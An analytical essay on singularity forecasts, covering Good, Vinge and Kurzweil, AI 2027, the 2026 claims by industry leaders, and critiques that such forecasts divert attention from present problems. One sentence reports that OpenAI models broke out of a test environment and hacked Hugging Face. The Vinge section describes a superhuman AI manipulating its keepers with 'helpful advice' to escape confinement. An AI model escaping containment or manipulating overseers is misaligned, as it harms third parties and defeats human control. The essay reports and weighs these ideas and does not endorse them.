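# Confident Predictions of a Technological Singularity and Their Effect on Present Action

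## What a technological singularity is and who predicts one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives change so fast that human affairs can no longer continue as before, or that people can no longer foresee them. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed it since the 1950s. In 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies said that it was close or had already begun. What they mean by the word partly determines whether their confidence is justified and how it affects decisions people make today.

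### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" first appeared in print in this sense in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam gives the subject one sentence and does not mention machine intelligence. On the next page he recalls that von Neumann guessed the course of the Second World War remarkably well, but then thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and was wrong.

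The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration" and later expected the curve of progress to turn vertical by 2025 at the latest. Alan Turing added machines to the idea. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he thought it probable in 1951 that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control.

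The statistician I. J. Good turned this expectation into an argument. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
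2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines still.
4. Those machines could design better ones in their turn, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

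Steps 1 to 3 follow almost from the definition. The weight falls on the repetition in step 4, because a process can repeat for ever and still not explode. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives the case in which each gain is half the one before: a machine that starts at 1 and adds a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, never gets past 2. He also separates skill at a task from skill at improving oneself. Neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, he pointed out, and this had done nothing to improve the learning algorithms, which people still had to refine by hand. (Walsh quotes Good without the proviso about docility, which makes the passage sound a good deal more cheerful than it is.)

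The argument also does not show whether or when someone will build the first machine. Good separately judged it "more probable than not" that this would happen within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with von Neumann's term "singularity". In January 1983 he published a one-page opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which Fisher and Severini regard as the first published statement that a singularity is inevitable. He was more certain that it would happen than about how it would happen technically. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote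 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also argued that if a singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He allowed that a singularity might be impossible, in which case he expected hardware performance to level off early in the 21st century because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex design work. He later presented the singularity as one of several scenarios in *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005), though it was still the one he had been "peddling" for years.

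### Three meanings of the word

Von Neumann, Good and Vinge described somewhat different ideas, and Fisher and Severini cite a count of at least nine overlapping theories since then. Most uses of the term refer to accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, or a point beyond which prediction fails.

Adams and von Neumann had in mind accelerating change, in which some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output, grows faster and faster. The best-known version is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". Acceleration alone need not lead to any special moment, as Walsh shows with two functions. The function 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite as t reaches 1, which is a mathematical singularity. The function 2^t doubles with every unit of time but is finite at every moment, and many believers in a singularity argue only for this kind of exponential growth. They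 also need a scale for measuring intelligence, since exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

An intelligence explosion requires feedback as well as speed. Intelligence must produce things that increase intelligence, which can then produce more. Someone can expect superhuman machines and still doubt this feedback. In 2016, Walsh thought such machines were 30 or 40 years away but considered a runaway improbable. An intelligence explosion could also occur in humans. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) distinguishes a singularity of artificial minds, which writers mostly describe as a danger, from one of enhanced humans, which they mostly describe as salvation. He blames much of the confusion in public debate on people mixing up the two.

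The idea of a prediction horizon comes from black holes. An event horizon surrounds a black hole, and no light escapes from inside it, so nobody outside can observe what happens there. Eden uses this to explain why people before a singularity could not foresee what follows it. The comparison also implies that the change is irreversible, because whatever crosses an event horizon cannot come back. Irreversibility is easy to confuse with unpredictability, but a change might be impossible to reverse and quite easy to foresee, or vice versa.

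Eden thinks that the senses of "singularity" belong together, and that every careful account combines acceleration, superintelligence and a break in history. But he also discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies the break. The three claims can therefore be separated, and each needs its own evidence. Rapid growth in computing power supports acceleration, but it does not show that machines can redesign themselves, much less that the future has become unknowable.

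Anyone who believes in the prediction horizon ought to have little to say about what lies beyond it. Vinge calls the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded" and reports that science-fiction writers felt an opaque wall across the future. Yet he then spends several pages describing what comes after: minds that exchange thoughts at enormous bandwidth, selves that copy and merge, and near-immortals who have outgrown the people they once were. He partly recognizes the problem, admitting that he can offer only analogies for the first months afterwards. Kurzweil is less cautious. Fisher and Severini report that he expects human and machine intelligence to fuse in the mid-2040s, and intelligence then to spread from Earth until it saturates the universe.

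A defender could reply that we can predict the broad outline of what follows a singularity, but not the details. That position is reasonable but much weaker, since the same could be said of most of history. The forecaster would also have to explain why the predictable part should include immortality, abundance, or extinction.

### Certain, probable and conditional forecasts

People differ in what they mean by a singularity and in the kind of claim they make about it. A confident forecast presents the event as certain or nearly so, or gives a narrow date. For example, the abstract of Vinge's 1993 paper states without qualification that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

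A probability distribution spreads belief over many possible dates and includes some chance that the event never happens. In July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks) by the end of the year. That price is one point on a distribution, and prices for the same question about each later year would fill in the rest. The traders were also betting on an announcement, which a company can make or withhold for its own reasons.

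A conditional forecast has the form "if these conditions hold, this follows". According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted in 2009 that humanity will give way to something "posthuman" if current technological trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain. Good's forecast of an explosion is also conditional, and the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the risks of advanced AI, took a similar position. It named no date for the explosion and declined to predict whether it would go well, because if the outcome were predetermined, "there would be no point in trying to intervene".

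These forecasts have to be judged in different ways. A forecast that names a date is wrong if the date passes without the predicted event. Neither outcome would prove an 11% chance wrong, so one can judge the traders only over many such bets. A conditional forecast is wrong only if its conditions are met and the predicted result doesn't follow, which makes it hard to refute. It is also easy to overstate, because a writer can simply stop mentioning the conditions.

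### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, classify people in the debate by what they expect and how much uncertainty they admit. "Transformationalists" hold that AGI is on the horizon and will change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable. They include Vinge, Kurzweil, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the coming progress "unstoppable". Weak transformationalists, exemplified by Bostrom, think it is likely.

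The skeptics are a looser group. Weak skeptics also try to forecast long-run technology, but they expect a different growth curve. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, believes that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Strong skeptics doubt long-run forecasting itself. The philosopher Margaret Boden thought that forecasters should focus on the short and medium term, and the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

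A strong transformationalist is sure of the outcome, while a strong skeptic is mostly sure that nobody can know it. The burden of proof is therefore uneven, and Fisher and Severini rightly find it heaviest for those who claim inevitability. Weak skeptics carry some of it too. Modis, for example, fitted an S-curve to Internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but use in the United States is now near 92%.

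The border between the two kinds of transformationalist is also not a firm one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had absorbed the same arguments, and note that about 68% of the respondents in the more recent survey came from conferences the pollsters had run. They consider this influence likely but cannot show it. Their suspicion is still a fair reason to be wary of treating such a survey as independent evidence.

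### The claims of 2026

On July 25, 2026, the podcast *Relentless* published an interview with Altman, "How to Start a Startup". About seventeen minutes in, by the timing in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (Küstür, 2026), he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He said he and his colleagues had talked about it at lunch ten years earlier, but not very seriously. He expected it to be "hugely positive" for the world. Four days before the episode appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and much of the press coverage discussed the two events together.

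It is hard to say which singularity Altman meant when he said humanity was already in one. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he had written that humanity was "past the event horizon". Yet The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* quotes him in the podcast as saying that the curve "can go one way or another", which is inconsistent with having passed a point of no return. He does not seem to have meant Good's machine either, since in 2025 he expected AI to overtake human intelligence across the board by 2030. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) cautions that his remark does not amount to a claim that OpenAI has achieved AGI. That leaves accelerating change with no single turning point, which is a milder claim than his wording suggests.

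Elon Musk has made the claim repeatedly, including in January 2026. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) describes the most recent instance, a post of November 22. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity, without saying which model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there is still no car that drives itself under all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Both men could be right about the facts and still disagree about whether driving is one of the "intellectual activities" that Good's definition covers.

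Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was more careful, saying in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* also reports Hassabis's estimate that AI could have 100 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed such talk as made up.

The fullest reply came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He mainly objects that, as far as he knows, none of the speakers has defined the word. He therefore considers several definitions himself and finds that none has been met. People have not merged with computers, and they can still foresee some of the future. No machine surpasses the best humans at everything. By his count, current systems can do at most two of the ten tasks he had earlier set as a test. Nor has technology escaped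 human control, because people could still switch it off, and he thinks greed is the main reason they do not.

The point about definitions seems to me the hardest to answer.

The argument from control is weaker, since Vinge predicted that competition would keep everyone from using a switch even if one existed. Marcus does not rule out superintelligence, though he thinks it unlikely this decade, and he calls Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word.

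Bostrom doubts that anyone would notice the singularity happening. He told Business Insider, in a remark that The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* repeats, that a person who falls into a large black hole crosses the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for good, while everything still looks the same. If Bostrom is right, the ordinary look of daily life in 2026 is no evidence against Altman, but Altman cannot cite experience as evidence either, because nobody can perceive the crossing. In current systems, Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of AI that improves AI, which Walsh could not find in 2016, but no capacity to keep learning. He compares working with today's models to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

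## The case for predicting a singularity and acting on the prediction

Bostrom suggests that everything would look the same on either side of a singularity. If he is right, anyone who wants warning of one has to look beyond daily life. Ray Kurzweil looks at long-run trends in technology, and Vernor Vinge looks at the rivalry between those who develop it. The two arguments are independent, so a reader who rejects Kurzweil's argument from trends still has to answer Vinge. Neither argument establishes what people should do, so proponents who want action now also have to show that waiting for proof would mean acting too late.

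### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Most forecasters assume that change will continue at today's pace, Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. By his estimate the pace of technical progress was doubling every decade, which would give the 21st century about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000. He explains the acceleration as follows:

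1. Any single technology follows an S-curve, which levels off as engineers exhaust what the method can do.
2. As the limit comes into view, the pressure to find another method grows, a point Kurzweil also makes in an exchange on the website Edge.
3. The successor takes over where the old technology flattens, because its designers can use the tools and knowledge that the old one left them. Computers, for example, help engineers to design better computers.
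4. Laid end to end, the S-curves form one long curve that keeps doubling.
5. Better and cheaper technology attracts more investment, so the doubling time itself gets shorter.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second a thousand dollars bought. The trend spans five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The number doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law, which describes how fast engineers fit more transistors onto a chip, covers only the fifth technology. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, so showing that transistors cannot shrink forever does not refute his argument.

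He also gives a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ constants. Kurzweil assumes that

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, the second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate is then c₁c₂N, which rises exponentially too, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. (The closed formula he prints for this case has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly than his equations imply, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

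The model has no term for improvements becoming harder to find, the possibility Walsh raised about self-improving machines. Kurzweil answers that each stage supplies more powerful tools for the next, and that technology will not approach the physical limits of computation this century.

Kurzweil thinks that thousands of unpredictable technology projects add up to a smooth trend, though he does not claim to know which company or design will win. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behavior of the whole gas very reliably.

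### How he arrives at 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil turns the law into dates by comparing computers with brains. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. Even if the brain is ten times as powerful as this estimate, computers would match it only a little more than three years later, assuming computing power doubles every year.

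In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain's hardware by about 2010 and personal computers to do so by about 2020. He recognized that a mind also needs software, which he expected to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He concluded that they would have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He had first predicted this for 2029 in a 1999 book.

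The 2045 date marks a much larger change. The research group AI Impacts (2015), in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed the calculation from the book. With the lower of Kurzweil's figures for the early 2030s, it looks like this:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Capacity that manufacturers add each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
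| Compared with all living human brains (10²⁶) | equal | a billion times as much |

Kurzweil counts only the second column as a singularity. AI Impacts finds this choice puzzling, because a yearly output equal to all human thought ought to be disruptive already. A factor of a billion makes more sense as an upper bound, by which point something drastic should have happened. The group also notes that Kurzweil argues software will improve fast but does not measure its progress in years, so readers cannot tell whether it will be ready when the hardware is.

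Between the table's two columns, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows a billionfold in about thirteen years, which is thirty doublings, or one roughly every five months. In 2005 Kurzweil gave a doubling time of about a year. His date therefore depends much more on step 5, the claim that growth keeps getting faster, than on exponential growth itself.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates and writes that humanity has "kept on schedule", although he now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. He cites language models such as GPT-4 as progress towards the 2029 prediction. Engineers made those models by training them on text, not by copying the brain, so he has kept that date despite a change in the expected method.

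### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge predicts that work would continue even if every government in the world understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it". Each government can reason that it gains by continuing if its rivals hold back and loses by holding back if they continue. Continuing is the better choice in both cases, even if all of them would prefer that nobody continued. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The argument does not depend on progress following a smooth curve. Fisher and Severini treat competition as a separate mechanism that Vinge added to his case in 1993, and suggest calling it a "competition explosion".

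Vinge applies the same reasoning to safety measures. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could safely use superhuman machines' results by confining the machines or building rules into them. Vinge replies that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favor the unrestricted version. He thinks physical confinement would fail too, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

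If Vinge is right about the incentives, people will keep trying to build such machines, but his argument does not establish whether or when they will succeed. It also assumes that rivals cannot monitor each other or punish anyone who breaks an agreement. An agreement they could enforce would change which choice was better.

Vinge argues that people can influence a singularity through small early actions. He writes that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions, though he admits that it may not be clear which action is the right one. He suggests working on combining people with computers as well as on AI. For example, he proposes chess tournaments open to human-computer teams and decision-support systems that users could guide as well as consult.

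### Why prepare before the date is certain

The practical argument is that people will get less warning than they need to prepare. Suppose a technology's effects double every year until nobody can ignore them. Five years before that point, the effects are at about 3% of that level, and seven years before, they are below 1%. A country that needs five years to write laws, train inspectors and develop safeguards has to begin while most people can still reasonably say little has happened.

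Kurzweil gives the Internet as a real example. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and hardly anyone noticed. Everybody noticed a decade later, when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same amount of time. An essay on Kurzweil's forecast at the economics website Econlib (2005) ends with the question of how anyone would know that the world was on such a path until it was almost at the end.

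Acting late is especially harmful if some mistakes are permanent. Societies usually regulate a technology after it has caused accidents, which works because they survive the accidents and can learn from them. Vinge lists human extinction among the possible results of a singularity. Even Kurzweil, an optimist, wrote in 2024 that "our very survival is in question" if people fail to meet the challenges on the way to 2045.

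This argument does not require a confident forecast. A one-in-ten chance of an irreversible disaster would justify starting the slowest preparations, as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. The argument therefore does not explain why proponents name dates.

### Why AI 2027 has a year in its title

One reason to make a specific prediction is that people can easily agree with a vague one and ignore it. Someone who hears that AI may change a great deal in the coming decades has no particular reason to do anything this year. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, instead published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and produce superhuman systems. In one ending the AI kills humanity, and in the other people slow AI development and survive.

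AI 2027 calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, for the same reason that the American military plays out a conflict over Taiwan. Writing down the whole sequence of events makes the writers notice questions they had missed and sometimes change their minds about how likely a step is. It also gives critics definite claims to dispute.

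Adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to come true, as co-author Eli Lifland explained in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team therefore aimed for a story that was as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has only about a 35% chance. So a reader can find every page of *AI 2027* believable and still be right to expect that the whole story won't happen.

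The year in the title is also easy to misread. Another co-author explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that when the project began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, meaning he thought it as likely as not to happen by then. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the single most likely year, and because it would have been "annoying to change". Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The co-author suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about an 80% chance that events will move more slowly.

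The mode of a forecast, its single most likely year, can be quite improbable. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is their most likely year, but they still think there is an 85% chance that the event happens in another year or never. People who read the title as a prediction that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027 miss this, but the authors share the blame, and at least one of them has since conceded that the first release should have made their uncertainty clearer. A dated story attracts attention that a probability distribution would not, and if superhuman AI doesn't arrive that year, many people will probably remember the date without the percentiles.

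### Clark's choice between exploring and retreating

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued for early action in a lecture at Oxford on May 20, 2026, which he published as *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026). He says people can explore the future by accepting that AI will keep improving and deciding what they want from it. The alternative, which he calls retreating from the present, is to dismiss the technology and then have to react in a hurry, as governments did when they responded too late to the exponential spread of COVID.

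Clark bases his forecast on steady improvement across more than 40 benchmarks and on the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are investing in computers for future AI systems. He predicts that by April 2027 people working with an AI will make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize. He expects AI systems to design their own successors without human help by December 2028.

He also draws on his own experience at work. When he returned from paternity leave in late February 2026, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing AI systems that wrote it for them. He had an AI read several hundred papers and compile 20 graphs of technical progress, a job he says would have taken him weeks.

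These experiences are good evidence of what AI can do inside a software company that builds and sells AI and employs enthusiasts, but much weaker evidence of how fast the rest of the economy will change. Clark thinks much of the world is in denial, but an organization may also adopt AI slowly because its work is harder to automate or its mistakes are more serious.

His choice leaves out people who take present systems seriously and still doubt his forecast. When he challenges his audience to tell him "how the world stays normal", he puts the burden of proof on them, though it is at least partly his because he is predicting something without precedent.

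The lecture is more persuasive about decisions that must be made now. Clark expects a shortage of computing power for several years, and asks whether markets alone should allocate it or societies should reserve some for science. People can debate that without agreeing on whether AI will design its successors in 2028 or 2048.

### The same forecast, opposite advice

Clark also said that slowing down would probably be good, if people could do it "elegantly". Without a coordinated global slowdown, he sees companies and countries racing each other. Vinge's view was similar, but he considered such a slowdown hopeless, while Clark says only that nobody has arranged one.

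People who agree that a singularity is coming can therefore disagree completely about what to do. Fisher and Severini separate the question of whether AGI will transform society from that of whether the change will be good, and note that public debate often skips to the second. They also report that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said his own worry comes from being "mildly depressed".

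Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and to overcome disease, poverty and pollution. If he is right, each year of delay means more people suffer from problems that could have been solved. He also argues that giving up dangerous technologies would drive the work underground and make it hard for responsible scientists to get the tools they need to defend everyone else. I. J. Good went further, claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

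Those who fear the outcome can answer that haste is the worse error. A ten-year delay would lose ten years of benefits if AI turns out well, but haste could lose the entire future if it turns out badly. Advocates of speed will reply that the people who die in those ten years are also gone forever, and that a careful developer who stops may lose the lead to a careless one. Settling this requires knowing how likely a catastrophe is, how much a delay would reduce that likelihood, and whether rivals would also slow down, none of which can be learned from the date of the singularity.

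### From "likely" to "reorganize the present"

The strongest version of the case does not depend on certainty. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, written by a proponent, lists fixed timescales and outcomes, hype and preoccupation with the subject among the faults of singularity enthusiasts, but argues that critics are wrong to dismiss the whole idea because of them. That argument is sound, though rebutting a bad objection does not give anyone a reason to believe in the singularity. The essay is weaker where it attributes the critics' doubts to a fear of death and extinction. A critic could attribute belief in the singularity to the hope of living for ever, and neither explanation would show who is right.

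Suppose, then, that a singularity is merely likely. Whether to act on it depends on more than its probability. Let p be the chance that it comes soon enough to matter, L the loss if it goes badly, r the share of that loss that some measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking, by a simple expected-value calculation, if

p × r × L > C.

If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a measure that would prevent 1% of the loss is worth up to a thousandth of L. For a loss as great as human extinction, that is an enormous amount, so proponents can argue for action without being sure. But if the measure does nothing (r = 0), it is worth nothing, even when the event is certain (p = 100%). The Singularity Institute made the same point about a predetermined outcome.

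It also matters whether r is positive or negative. Strict rules might prevent a disaster, or they might let a less careful developer take the lead, as Kurzweil fears. If nobody knows which, a larger L multiplies the possible benefit and the possible harm by the same factor, so high stakes don't help anyone choose a policy.

Proponents also need to show that a measure has to begin now. The lead-time argument supports an early start on work that takes years, such as training inspectors or finding ways to control advanced systems. It gives much less support to writing detailed rules for machines that nobody has built, because people will know more about them later. The first million dollars spent on AI safety may also do far more good than the last billion, so a sound case for spending more on it does not by itself justify reorganizing an economy or a person's life around a predicted date.

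Some policies based on the forecast are riskier than others. Econlib pointed out that if Kurzweil is correct, growth will make the American trade deficit, the cost of Social Security and Medicare, and even gloomy scenarios for global warming look trivial by about 2040. A government that relied on this could stop worrying about all of them, but it would be in serious trouble if the growth didn't come. Kurzweil's own proposal to Congress didn't carry this risk. He asked for a large program to develop rapid defenses against newly engineered viruses, which could also help against natural epidemics even if a singularity never came.

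## The case that the predictions draw attention from present problems

Critics say that most talk of a singularity does harm whether or not one ever comes, because it takes attention, money and political effort away from problems that people could work on now. This claim combines four complaints: people ask the wrong questions, distant problems compete with present ones for limited attention, people put off work in the hope that a future technology will do it, and people come to believe nothing they do matters. Each complaint can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

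### Nordmann's two extrapolations

The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann argued to engineers that the predictions draw attention from present problems in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), an article in *IEEE Spectrum*. He doubts that technology is speeding up. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, airplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. Apart from computers and the birth-control pill, he could think of little in his own lifetime to match that. But his claim that the predictions divert attention rests on two examples of people extending a trend too far.

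The first is the brain-machine interface. In 2002 people could use one to send a computer 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts reasoned that at this rate the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. That date depends on which curve one draws through the two points. If users gained another 38 bits a minute every four years, they would reach only about 22 letters a minute by 2020, far slower than speech, but if their speed multiplied by 20 every four years, they would overtake speech before 2014.

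Nordmann himself objects that both curves leave out what limits the speed. Users had to concentrate hard to send each bit. Removing that effort would take a much better understanding of how thoughts relate to brain processes, which a faster device of the same kind would not provide.

His other example is the "lab on a chip", which takes many measurements from a single drop of blood. Some people assumed that it would improve as computer chips had, and began to worry that doctors would routinely tell patients about incurable diseases they would later develop. Nordmann replies that doctors already have more data than they can use. Predicting a disease also requires advances in pathology and physiology, which a better chip does not bring. These people feared the technology, so his complaint applies to worried ethicists as much as to enthusiasts.

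He concludes that in both cases the public debates an almost magical transformation and neglects the problems that existing technology causes in "the here and now". The examples are good evidence of careless forecasting, but they don't yet show that the forecasts diverted attention from present problems, because he doesn't name a problem that anyone neglected as a result.

### How an "if" becomes a fact

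Nordmann had been more specific a year earlier in *If and Then* (2007), a paper on the ethics of nanotechnology. It describes a habit of arguing from a possible technology ("if this is ever built") to a consequence that seems urgent ("then we must decide what to do about it"). Once people are discussing the consequence, they stop asking whether the technology is likely.

His clearest example is immortality. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research will soon stop aging is already complicit in murder, so a doubt about a fact becomes a moral offense. He also cites the proposal to rewrite criminal codes so that courts can hold intelligent machines responsible.

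Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. People first asked whether the warming trend was real, whether it would continue and what could stop it, rather than debating the ethics of life in a flooded Netherlands. Those questions are about the past and present, where there is evidence to examine. For a promised technology, he would similarly ask how credible the promise is and which existing problem it would solve.

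He also says that ethicists worried about machines that read thoughts out of the brain while overlooking deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using to send signals into it. Switching on a stimulator relieves tremors and severe depression, and it can alter a patient's mood. The complaint needs examples like this, in which people neglect a real question because of a speculative one whose answer affects no decision that anyone now faces. Nordmann establishes only part of this. He cites an ethicist who was already writing about deep-brain stimulation, and he does not show that more would have done so without the talk of mind-reading.

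Henry Farrell, a political scientist, extends the complaint from single technologies to all of politics in *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* (2026). People normally think of the past as fixed and the future as open. In singularity stories, he argues, the future is fixed: either machines master people or people master machines. Writers then interpret the present only by which outcome it makes more likely, and any concern that affects neither becomes irrelevant. He cites *AI 2027* as a fine example of the genre. For example, patients at a hospital that buys a diagnostic program may want to know whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, but that question has no place in a story about who will control superintelligence.

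Farrell complains that influential policymakers treat thought experiments as predictions, and that this drives out other ways of thinking. He does not object to the thought experiments themselves, which he calls "moderately disciplined guesswork". He names no policymakers or decisions, and he concedes that the situation may be changing as people worry more about economic disruption. One could test his claim by comparing how officials justified decisions about AI before and after they began treating a thought experiment as a prediction, and seeing which concerns had disappeared.

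Speculation also has defenders. Diane Michelfelder, in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, argues that it can bring out values people would otherwise overlook, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions nobody would otherwise ask. Grunwald, another philosopher in the nanotechnology debate, accepts speculation as a way to explore ideas, provided that people are clear about how little they know, but denies that it counts as applied ethics. Nordmann's view is similar. He thinks philosophers should take improbable scenarios seriously enough to learn from them without believing them.

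It is harder to decide what to do about a scenario that is improbable but not impossible. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption. Nordmann saw this as a trick that shifts the burden of proof onto those who decline to prepare. But Bostrom had only asked people to consider the possibility, and a small chance of a very large loss can justify some preparation. Nordmann also recommends waiting, in some cases, until a problem appears, which is risky if the safeguards take years to build. The heads of the largest AI companies now talk about human-level AI as close at hand, so ethicists who followed a rule in 2007 to ignore it as incredible would have lost nearly twenty years.

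### Competition for limited attention

Nordmann calls ethical concern "a scarce resource" that people should not squander on incredible futures. This complaint applies even to sensible speculative questions, because they take up time that someone could have spent on something more urgent.

In Edge's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett feared a more urgent problem than the singularity, that people would hand control of their affairs to machines that cannot think. Each step makes sense. A calculator is faster than pencil and paper, and a satellite navigator keeps better track of where a driver is. If a program diagnoses disease better than any doctor, hospitals ought to use it, and a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people did not overestimate what the machines understand or lose their own skills.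 He expected people to do both, and then to depend on systems that might stop working. They already depended on the Internet, whose collapse he thought could destroy society within days.

Dennett was writing when IBM's question-answering system Watson was new and impressive, and today's systems are much less "clueless" than the ones he had in mind. His argument still applies, because the more reliable a system is, the less people practice without it and the less likely they are to notice when it is wrong.

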